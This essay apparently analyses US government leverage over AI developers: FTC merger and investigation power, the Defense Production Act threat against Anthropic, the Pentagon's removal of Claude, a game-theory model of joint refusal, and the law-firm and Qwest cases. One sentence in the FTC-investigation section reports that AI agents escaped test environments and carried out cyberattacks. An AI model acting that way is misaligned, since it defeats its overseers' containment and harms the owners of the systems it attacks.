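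The case is stronger evidence that officials do favors for companies than that they punish them. Still, an AI company would be at a disadvantage if its rivals could settle this way and it could not. It could go to trial, but it would have to keep the deal in place until then.

### Merger conditions about speech

Some settlements have included political conditions. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. Under the consent order, Omnicom may not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political or ideological views. Individual clients can still choose where their ads appear. The FTC argued that with fewer large agencies, it would be easier for them to coordinate boycotts, which could harm competition. Critics said the commission was using a merger to protect conservative media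 and interfere with advertisers' speech. The FTC made the order final in September, and the merger closed in November.

In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's $8 billion merger with Paramount by a 2–1 vote. The merger needed FCC approval because it transferred control of the broadcast licenses held by Paramount's CBS stations. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to hear complaints of bias at CBS, to offer a range of viewpoints, and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

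The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed these promises as a way to restore trust in the network's news. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, objecting to government control over newsroom decisions. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's own lawsuit over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount said the lawsuit was unrelated to the merger. The deal closed that August.

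The FCC can hold up a merger more easily than the antitrust agencies can, because the merging companies need its approval and it does not have to sue. This power has little effect on most AI developers, since they own no broadcast stations. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Amazon both need FCC licenses for their satellites.

An antitrust agency could ask an AI company to loosen its usage policy in return for clearing an acquisition. The company could refuse and wait for the agency to sue, and the agency would then have to explain to a judge how the policy relates to competition. The startup being acquired might be less willing to wait, especially if it was short of money.

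### Media Matters and the cost of an investigation

An agency can also burden a company that has no merger pending. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Media Matters had published an article criticizing Elon Musk and X, and the FTC was investigating whether groups had organized advertising boycotts.

According to a D.C. Circuit order (2025), the FTC demanded Media Matters' financial statements and budgets, its studies of online advertising and the underlying data, and its communications with anyone about labeling content as hate speech or misinformation. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* describes public statements in which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and others cast the investigation as a response to "leftists" silencing conservatives.

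Media Matters sued in June, and in August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand as probable retaliation for protected speech. A company normally can't challenge a demand in court until the agency tries to enforce it, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation called it "almost unheard of" for a judge to step in earlier. But in October the D.C. Circuit refused, 2–1, to suspend the injunction, partly because its precedents allow early First Amendment challenges to sweeping demands, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explained.

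The FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026, after a difficult appeals court hearing. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues related to Media Matters, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a loss. Media Matters (2026) announced on May 4 that the FTC had signed a binding agreement never to reissue the demand or send a similar one.

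Getting the injunction took about three months, and ending the case took almost a year. The case settled before the D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal, so the next target has a helpful example but no binding appellate decision.

### AI companies' own exposure

A frontier AI company needs merger clearance only when it takes part in a large deal. If it refuses a government demand, it can reduce its exposure to merger review by postponing acquisitions or by hiring engineers instead of buying their employer. It cannot avoid a filing just by calling a purchase a license, since the agencies treat an exclusive license as an asset. For a company that grows mainly by selling its own models, as Anthropic has, a blocked acquisition would be far less damaging than losing its customers.

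Investigations are harder to avoid. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). It had opened the inquiry that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covered METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and that the agency would probably demand information within weeks. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

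The FTC has not disclosed the scope of its investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, and opening one does not mean it will accuse anyone of wrongdoing (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026)). The inquiry concerns consumer protection rather than mergers, but it could still take up a great deal of Anthropic's staff time and force the company to hand over internal documents.

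No one has shown that either agency opened a case, delayed a merger or pressed an investor because an AI company refused a government demand. The FTC's inquiry is weak evidence of retaliation against Anthropic, because it also covers OpenAI, which had agreed to classified work for the Pentagon. Both companies had reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, which gave the FTC an ordinary reason to investigate.

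### Pressure through investors and cloud partners

The largest investors in AI developers have more to fear from antitrust enforcement than the developers do.

| Investor | Ties to AI developers | Federal antitrust matters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shareholder in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers | FTC monopoly suit filed in 2023 |
| Google | Shareholder in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers | Courts found illegal monopolies in search (2024) and advertising technology (2025) |
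| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring; also invested in Anthropic | Broad FTC investigation opened in late 2024 |

The Google search case shows how a suit against an investor can threaten an AI company that is not a defendant. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt the company and reduce competition. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, citing possible unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In September Mehta restricted Google's exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The department had proposed and abandoned the forced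 sale well before Anthropic's public refusal, so the proposal was not punishment for that refusal.

Forcing Google to sell its stake would also do Anthropic less harm now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The sale could push down the share price, but Anthropic would keep the money Google had already invested.

The agencies may also scrutinize the investments themselves. Buying a minority stake can require a merger filing, though purely passive holdings of up to 10% and convertible securities that do not yet carry votes are exempt. But the agencies can investigate an exempt deal, or sue over one they earlier allowed to close, so past purchases are never entirely safe from challenge.

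For a developer, losing a cloud partner's cooperation would be more serious than losing a shareholder. In a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, FTC staff (2025) found that the investors required developers to spend much of the money on the investors' own cloud services, and warned that this could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers.

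Suppose officials offered Amazon an easier settlement of its monopoly case if it stopped expanding Anthropic's computing capacity. Amazon could blame a chip shortage. But it would lose sales and damage its own investment in Anthropic, which could try to get the capacity from Google or Microsoft. To cut Anthropic off, officials would need to press all three companies. These companies also get licenses from the Commerce Department for chips in their overseas data centers, so officials could use those licenses as well as antitrust to press them.

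If Anthropic learned of the pressure on its partners, it could bring a retaliation claim, but the pressure would be difficult to discover. The Tunney Act requires a company settling with the Justice Department to disclose its contacts with officials about the deal. HPE left out some of these contacts, which came to light only because the states intervened and questioned witnesses under oath. The act does not cover settlements with the FTC, the agency suing Amazon.

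## Whether the government can do without the company

The government loses little by canceling a contract or delaying a license if it can easily replace the company it is punishing. Anthropic was hard to replace in February 2026. The military was using Claude on classified systems just before a war with Iran, and Hegseth threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude. By October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, although one of its agencies had meanwhile sought out the company's newest model.

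### What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

Hegseth would have needed Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. Title III instead provides loans, purchases and subsidies to encourage companies to expand production.

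The president cannot use the act to take a company's property. The 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Under the act, Hegseth therefore could only have ordered Anthropic to supply something, not seized Claude's weights.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) argued the day after the ultimatum that the act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides. The simplest demand would have been for Claude Gov, which Anthropic already supplied, but without the two restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have pointed out that its Pentagon terms had always contained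 both restrictions. The Pentagon could have answered that the rule covers matters such as price, since otherwise any supplier could escape the act by writing conditions into its standard contract.

A demand to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks is arguably a new product. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture, and thought it was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated the First Amendment by making it build a model that expressed values it rejected, though courts have not settled how far that argument applies to AI.

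The Pentagon might not have needed Anthropic to retrain the model at first. Because Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, an order removing them would have let the Pentagon use the current model for any task Claude didn't refuse. But AI models go out of date quickly, and each new version would have depended on Anthropic's good faith. A developer working under compulsion could do mediocre work, and officials would struggle to prove it. The act is better suited to goods such as steel, which a buyer can inspect on delivery.

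### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, but in December Congress extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). So they were available when Hegseth made his threat. The service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend them another five years.

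The administration kept using the Defense Production Act after the September deadline. In October, the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries. Trump invoked the act again on October 22 to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). This suggests that Congress had extended the act's powers, perhaps in the stopgap funding law of September 2. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reported that the stopgap extended some other expiring authorities to December 11. If the act has the same deadline, its powers will lapse then unless Congress renews them again.

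During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains. They can arguably still place orders under priority contracts already awarded. A company with no such contract would therefore be safe from a new order until Congress acted.

### Essential and dangerous

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the threat to invoke the act as evidence of motive. Invoking it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet three days after the threat, Hegseth announced that the company was a danger to national security. Lin found this inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic might secretly poison its models.

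The government can partly answer that a customer may depend on a supplier it distrusts, and might reasonably compel it to keep delivering until a replacement is ready. That would explain why Hegseth wanted up to six more months of service. It does not explain his threat, because he proposed to compel Anthropic if it kept its restrictions and to forgo the designation if it lifted them. If he had feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to supply software for combat would have increased the danger.

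Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation. The administration had little need for an order, since Anthropic had already promised to help with the transition. Using the act could also have made it harder to renew. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

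### Removing Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day removal order covered its own systems and networks as well as its contractors' work. Lin dated the order March 5, but it is dated March 6 in the Washington litigation, so the deadline fell on September 1 or 2.

Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" and did not depend on any single vendor of language models, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Replacing Claude was harder for the military. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters reporting in The Jerusalem Post. Engineers replacing the model had to check that each one still worked.

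Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

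On September 10, after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael claimed that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He cited no test results, and he had a strong reason to say the move had gone well because he had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it.

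Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build AI agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison offers little evidence about the replacement models.

On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products (summarized in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The report came 220 days after Hegseth's post and about five weeks after the deadline.

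The Pentagon did depend on Claude, but for months rather than years. A company in this position has the most leverage during a war, when using it would look worst. Anthropic could have threatened to withdraw the model during those months, but a threat would have confirmed the government's complaint that it was an unreliable supplier. It offered continued service instead.

Michael said that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, because the leading developer can change from month to month. A military that keeps several models ready can drop one much faster, so the next company to refuse may have even less time before the Pentagon can replace it.

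### The government and Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic produced a model that other officials wanted. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to the model, Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix software weaknesses. Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it gave national security customers free help securing critical software.

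Within ten days the White House was negotiating over wider government use of Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and news outlets reported that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies that wanted the model. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos Preview and that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools. At the time, the Pentagon's lawyers were telling the courts that those tools endangered national security.

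Senator Mark Warner gave one reason for the interest. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that he cited the NSA's director as saying the model had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". A US official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood and that the agency had been testing the security of internal networks. Even if the official is right, the NSA was trusting the model with sensitive work.

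Agencies had trouble getting Mythos. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that a lack of instructions from the White House was holding up adoption. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic that month then cut off parts of the NSA, along with foreigners, from Mythos 5, though Defense One reported that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

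Commerce lifted that order on June 30, and in August Lin noted that the government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic. The Pentagon's October statement, taken literally, means the NSA, a Pentagon agency, has also stopped using Anthropic's models, but the statement does not cover civilian agencies. The two sides have not announced a settlement.

Mythos is good evidence that officials will deal with a company they have blacklisted if its product is good enough. It is weaker evidence that refusal works, because finding software flaws involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, so officials could pursue Mythos without conceding anything on those two restrictions. The company's advantage may also be short-lived. By June the government was asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests it thought a rival's model was nearly as sensitive.

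### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes in its February agreement for classified networks, but said the agreement also ruled out the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow.

In a podcast recorded on March 2, Lawfare's Alan Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on existing law and Pentagon guidelines for its limits, while the Pentagon was content because it could change the guidelines. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its limits to hold even if the rules changed.

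OpenAI revised the wording within days, after critics made similar objections. It announced new language barring the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement before using its models. These changes added real limits, but it is arguable whether the ban on "intentional" surveillance covers an agency that buys data in bulk and finds Americans' information in it.

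In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about them. He was writing about a competitor on the day it replaced his company, so the memo is poor evidence of what the contract says. His refusal may have helped OpenAI. The Pentagon needed another supplier quickly and had just been criticized for rejecting limits on surveillance, so OpenAI could probably ask for more than it could have a month earlier.

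Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every new AI contract, so the agreements the Pentagon announced with seven companies in May presumably contain it, even if they also include limits the companies negotiated. One of the seven, Reflection, makes openly available models. A customer that has downloaded such a model can usually keep running it without the developer's help, so a later refusal by the developer is much less effective.

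### Two companies facing the same demand

Suppose the government demands the same contract term from companies A and B, which make equally good models. The business is worth 10 points, which the companies split if both sign. If one refuses alone, the other gets all the business and the government penalizes the refuser by 4 points. If both refuse, the government drops the term, and they split the business on their own conditions. Each company also gains 3 points if neither supplies a model for the disputed use.

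| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 10, B: −4 |
| **A refuses** | A: −4, B: 10 | A: 8, B: 8 |

If B signs, A gets 5 points by signing and loses 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 10 by signing and 8 by refusing. A does better by signing in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sign and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both refused.

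If only one company refuses here, the contract goes to the other and the government still gets the use it wanted, so the company that refused doesn't get the 3 points for preventing that use. Removing the penalty would not change the outcome, because a company would still get 0 for refusing alone and 5 for accepting. The government can therefore get commercially minded companies to accept its term without punishing anyone, provided it has a second supplier.

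If each company cared more about preventing the use, and valued that at 6 points, joint refusal would be worth 11 points to each, more than the 10 it would get by signing while the other refused. Each would then refuse if it trusted the other to refuse, but would still sign if it did not.

Anthropic refused without that assurance, so it must have put a high value on staying out of the disputed uses even if other companies supplied AI for them. In the table, that value would have to exceed 9 points. Anthropic told Lin's court that giving up the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The value could also include keeping employees or customers who would leave if the company signed. The real penalty may also have been smaller than the table assumes, given how fast Anthropic's revenue grew.

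A company could also refuse successfully on its own if its model were much better than its rival's, since switching would leave the government with a worse model. Claude's head start in classified systems gave Anthropic a few months of this kind of advantage.

Joint refusal is less certain to work than the table implies, because the government might penalize both companies instead of dropping its demand. With the same numbers, joint refusal beats joint signing only if the government is more than 75% likely to drop its demand. The government would also have a better case for using the Defense Production Act, because it could no longer say that other vendors were available.

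The government needs only one willing supplier with a good enough model, and the more companies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. If seven companies each had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of one another, the chance that all seven would refuse would be about 48%.

### What antitrust law allows

Two companies in this position would like to promise each other that they will refuse, but the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington who defended poor people at public expense agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price fixing, even if the lawyers' cause was good.

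AI companies could argue that their agreement had nothing to do with price. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi as political expression. But the boycotters were mainly customers demanding equal treatment, whereas AI developers would be competing sellers agreeing on the terms they offer a buyer. A safety argument might also fail, since in 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

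The law is therefore uncertain on whether competitors can jointly refuse the government for purely ethical reasons, and the risk is large. Companies convicted under the Sherman Act can be fined $100 million or more, and the government can sue for triple its own losses as a customer. The Justice Department, whose leaders the president can fire, would decide whether to prosecute. The Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defense for some agreements between competitors, but only those the government sponsors.

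Each company can still decide for itself, even if it knows what its rivals have decided. When Amodei refused publicly, every other developer could see where Anthropic stood, but he didn't ask any of them to follow. But a company that offered to refuse if its rivals did would risk an FTC complaint for inviting them to collude.

Competitors can also lobby or petition the government together. The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief for Anthropic told Lin's court that the penalties would chill professional debate about the technology's dangers, including its potential for "catastrophic misuse". The brief could help Anthropic in court, but it did not reduce the number of vendors available to Hegseth, because OpenAI and Google kept supplying the Pentagon.

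Companies could jointly ask Congress to prohibit the two uses. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, so no company would lose business to a rival by respecting the limits. The contract term allowing all lawful uses would then exclude these two because they would be illegal.

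## What happened when companies in other industries refused

Anthropic's revenue grew after it refused the Pentagon, but its reserves are unusually large, so its experience is weak evidence about other companies. Earlier, in 2025, Trump ordered agencies to cut off several large law firms. Some sued and others settled. In 2001 the telephone company Qwest declined a request from the National Security Agency, and its former chief executive later claimed that the agency took away contracts in response.

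### What the law-firm orders threatened

Between March 6 and April 9, 2025, Trump signed executive orders against five law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. He objected to their past clients and colleagues, such as Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign (Perkins Coie) and the former special counsel Robert Mueller (WilmerHale). Most of the orders also attacked the firms' diversity policies.

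The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to review the firms' government contracts. A lawyer without a clearance cannot work on a case involving classified evidence, and one barred from a regulator's offices cannot meet officials there for a client.

The orders also affected the firms' clients. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* explains that government contractors had to disclose whether they had hired the firms. Those that had could lose federal contracts. This pressure on clients resembled Hegseth's secondary boycott. Perkins Coie told the court that its fifteen largest clients, which supplied about a quarter of its revenue, all held or sought government work.

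None of the firms had refused a government demand when Trump signed the orders. Four of them refused afterwards, by suing instead of bargaining. Their experience is therefore better evidence of how a business withstands a penalty than of what provokes one.

### Four firms sued and nine settled

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Paul Weiss settled six days after Trump signed an order against it, and eight other firms made deals before he issued any against them. The nine firms that made deals promised $940 million in free legal work for causes that they and the president supported.

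| Firm | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million each |
| Skadden, Milbank, Willkie Farr, Cadwalader | $100 million each |
| Paul Weiss | $40 million |

Paul Weiss settled even though a judge had already blocked part of a very similar order against Perkins Coie. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that clients had said they would leave and that the firm could not survive a long dispute with the administration. The firm thought winning in court would not help enough, because clients would still see it as "persona non grata" with the government. The day before the deal, the firm told a judge that one client had dismissed it over the order against Paul Weiss.

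The settlement was cheap by comparison. Paul Weiss promised $40 million over Trump's term, about 1.5% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $2.6 billion. It also agreed to end its diversity policies and to take on clients without regard to politics. Trump then withdrew the order.

### What winning in court achieved

All four firms that sued won in the district court in Washington, and each got some protection within six days of the order against it. Anthropic waited 27 days for its injunction.

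| Firm | Order signed (2025) | First court block | Order struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6 | March 12 | May 2 |
| Jenner & Block | March 25 | March 28 | May 23 |
| WilmerHale | March 27 | March 28 | May 27 |
| Susman Godfrey | April 9 | April 15 | June 27 |

In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell wrote that no president had ever issued orders like these against a law firm. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), described the order as one of a series against firms that had not bowed to the administration's "political orthodoxy". Presidents of both parties had appointed the four judges. Judge Richard Leon granted WilmerHale's motion only in part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), but he too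 found the order unconstitutional.

The early court rulings blocked only parts of some executive orders, and by May 2025 the government had suspended the clearances of two WilmerHale lawyers and one at Jenner & Block. The final judgments went further. The injunction in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* required the government to tell everyone it had asked about ties to the firm that they need not reply and would face no consequences for staying silent. The government also had to disregard any answers it had already received. This addressed clients' fear of losing government contracts, although a judge cannot order clients to return to the firm.

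The government appealed, but on March 2, 2026, it moved to drop the appeals. WilmerHale called this "clearly the right" decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. The Justice Department reversed that decision the next day, and the D.C. Circuit later let it continue the appeals. The firms cited the short-lived move to drop the appeals in their filings that month (Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026)).

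A three-judge panel heard the case on May 14. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, focused on the clearances. According to Curriden's *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (2026), he said courts could not review a president's decision to deny clearances, even to an entire religious or ethnic group. Judges Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard pressed him on how far that power went. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority against Anthropic, asked whether precedent left the court any room to review the clearances at all. One lawyer who followed the argument thought the clearances were among the government's best chances of reversing part of its losses, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026).

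Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but the court appears not to have issued one by early December. It heard a related case the same day, over the revoked clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) argues that courts can review a clearance decision made in retaliation. Whether they can matters to AI companies because Anthropic needed a facility clearance for its classified work. If courts cannot review clearance decisions, officials could shut a company out of that work without designating it a supply-chain risk. However, the lawyers' cases concern individuals and might not settle the question for companies.

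### Clients, departures and revenue

The four firms stayed in business because they won in court, but they reported anxious clients and lost work. Leon had written that WilmerHale's "very survival" was at stake. Nobody could test that prediction because he blocked much of the order within a day. By November 2025, Perkins Coie was healthy enough to announce a merger with the international firm Ashurst.

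Some clients favored the firms that fought. By June 2025, eleven companies, including Oracle, Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and McDonald's, were reportedly sending more work to firms that had not settled or moving work away from firms that had. Several of these companies are federal contractors, so doing business with the government did not always deter clients from favoring firms that fought it.

The firms that settled lost some lawyers. Four prominent partners left Paul Weiss to start their own firm, associates resigned from Skadden in protest, and Cadwalader had a run of departures that press reports linked to its deal. But these losses do not seem to have done lasting financial damage. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, harshly criticizes the settlements but cites the legal commentator David Lat's view that they had not turned out badly for the firms. Masnick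 also found little sign that the firms had done much of the free work they promised.

Revenue cannot show which group chose better. Large law firms earn much of their money from mergers and commercial lawsuits, and demand for those varies for reasons unrelated to Trump. The firms also differed before the orders. Susman Godfrey is a small firm that specializes in trials, while Kirkland & Ellis handles many corporate deals that need federal approval, so Kirkland had more to fear from unfriendly regulators.

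The firms' dealings with Trump continued after they settled. Weeks after the last deals, he ordered the attorney general to arrange free legal help for police officers, and critics expected him to call on the firms that had settled. Masnick wrote that by July 2026 the deals were causing a new fight with the president. An AI company that accepted one contract term to end a dispute would face a similar risk of further demands.

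The orders also affected firms that had neither sued nor settled. Reuters found a sharp decline in major firms challenging government policies in court. Paul Clement, who argued the appeal for the four firms, told the judges that the administration had "shouted from the rooftops" partly to get other firms to negotiate. If that was the aim, the orders had largely achieved it by April 11, when the last of the nine firms settled, three weeks before Howell issued the first final judgment. A company in a dispute with the government may now also have more trouble finding a large firm willing to represent it.

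### Qwest and the NSA

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, until 2002. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said that he had visited the NSA's headquarters on February 27, 2001, to discuss Groundbreaker, the agency's plan to hand much of its unclassified computer and telephone network to contractors. He said officials also made another request, which the released papers did not identify, and that he declined it because he thought it might be illegal. He claimed that the NSA then denied Qwest work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

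The records support the part of this story in which the NSA asked Qwest for something and Qwest declined. James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business and attended the meeting, told government interviewers that the agency was disappointed by the company's decision. He recalled that Nacchio had treated the request as a legal problem and might have agreed if someone had found a lawful way to do it.

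There is much less evidence that Qwest lost the contracts because it refused. In July 2001 the NSA awarded Groundbreaker, worth about $2 billion over ten years, to a group led by Computer Sciences Corporation. Several teams had competed for it, so Qwest may have lost for ordinary reasons. The Justice Department and the NSA declined to comment on Nacchio's claim when the papers came out.

Nacchio raised the matter while defending himself against criminal charges. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of 19 counts of insider trading for selling $52 million of Qwest stock in the spring of 2001. Prosecutors said he knew the company was likely to miss its revenue targets. He wanted to argue that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the shortfall, and that the NSA's alleged retaliation explained why they never came.

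He therefore had a strong personal reason to make the claim, but the verdict does not disprove it. The trial judge ruled that the secret contracts were irrelevant to the charges, so the jury never considered whether the NSA had punished Qwest. An appeals panel overturned the conviction because the judge had excluded an expert witness, but the full court reinstated it in 2009 by one vote.

After his release from prison in 2013, Nacchio said he believed his prosecution was also retaliation. Qwest's accounting is a simpler explanation, since the company paid $250 million in 2004 to settle federal charges of accounting fraud. The government also did not shut Qwest out for good. In 2007 the General Services Administration chose it, along with AT&T and Verizon, for a major federal telecommunications program.

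### What carries over to AI companies

The law firms' dependence on clients applies only partly to AI developers. A client can dismiss a law firm at any time, and partners who leave can take clients with them, so a firm can shrink within weeks. Business customers need much longer to replace Claude, which gives an AI developer more time to reach a judge. Clients also hire some law firms partly for their good standing with federal officials, while Anthropic's customers mostly want a capable model. This may help explain why Anthropic kept growing while Paul Weiss feared collapse.

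The government could also do without the law firms more easily than it could do without Qwest. It did not depend on the firms for anything, so it had no practical reason to hold back. Qwest carried calls for customers across much of the western United States. If the NSA wanted access to that network, as later press reports suggested, another company could not simply provide it. An AI developer with capable rivals lacks that protection, because the government could turn to one of them instead.

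A long dispute is more dangerous for an AI company than for a law firm, because a law firm can operate without raising billions of dollars from investors. Qwest, which had heavy debts and ambitious revenue targets, is the closer comparison. Losing an expected contract could have hurt its share price even if existing customers stayed. A smaller AI developer that had promised investors rapid growth could face the same problem.

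Publicity helped the law firms in court. Trump had stated his objections in signed orders, so the judges did not have to guess at his motives, and four firms facing nearly identical orders could cite one another's victories. Qwest's dispute stayed secret for years. Nacchio could not have explained it to investors without disclosing classified information, and by the time the public heard his account, he was a criminal defendant. Anthropic's dispute was much more like the law firms', but a dispute over a classified use of AI could easily resemble Qwest's.

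Employees can also change a company's incentive to refuse. In April 2025 Rachel Cohen, who had left Skadden in protest, and the law professor Kevin Cope argued that the firms were in a prisoner's dilemma. They urged law students to boycott the firms that had settled, which would make it harder for those firms to hire. Skilled AI researchers are scarcer than law graduates, so a similar threat could have more effect on an AI company.

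### Why these cases cannot give a rate

A few cases chosen for their prominence cannot show how often companies hold out. Even among the law firms, the share that held out varies widely depending on which firms are counted. Four of the five firms that received executive orders sued, or 80%. Including the eight that settled before receiving one lowers the share to four of thirteen, or about 31%. Both figures exclude Covington & Burling, which lost some clearances under an earlier presidential memorandum. It neither sued nor settled, and it kept representing the former special counsel whose case had drawn Trump's attention.

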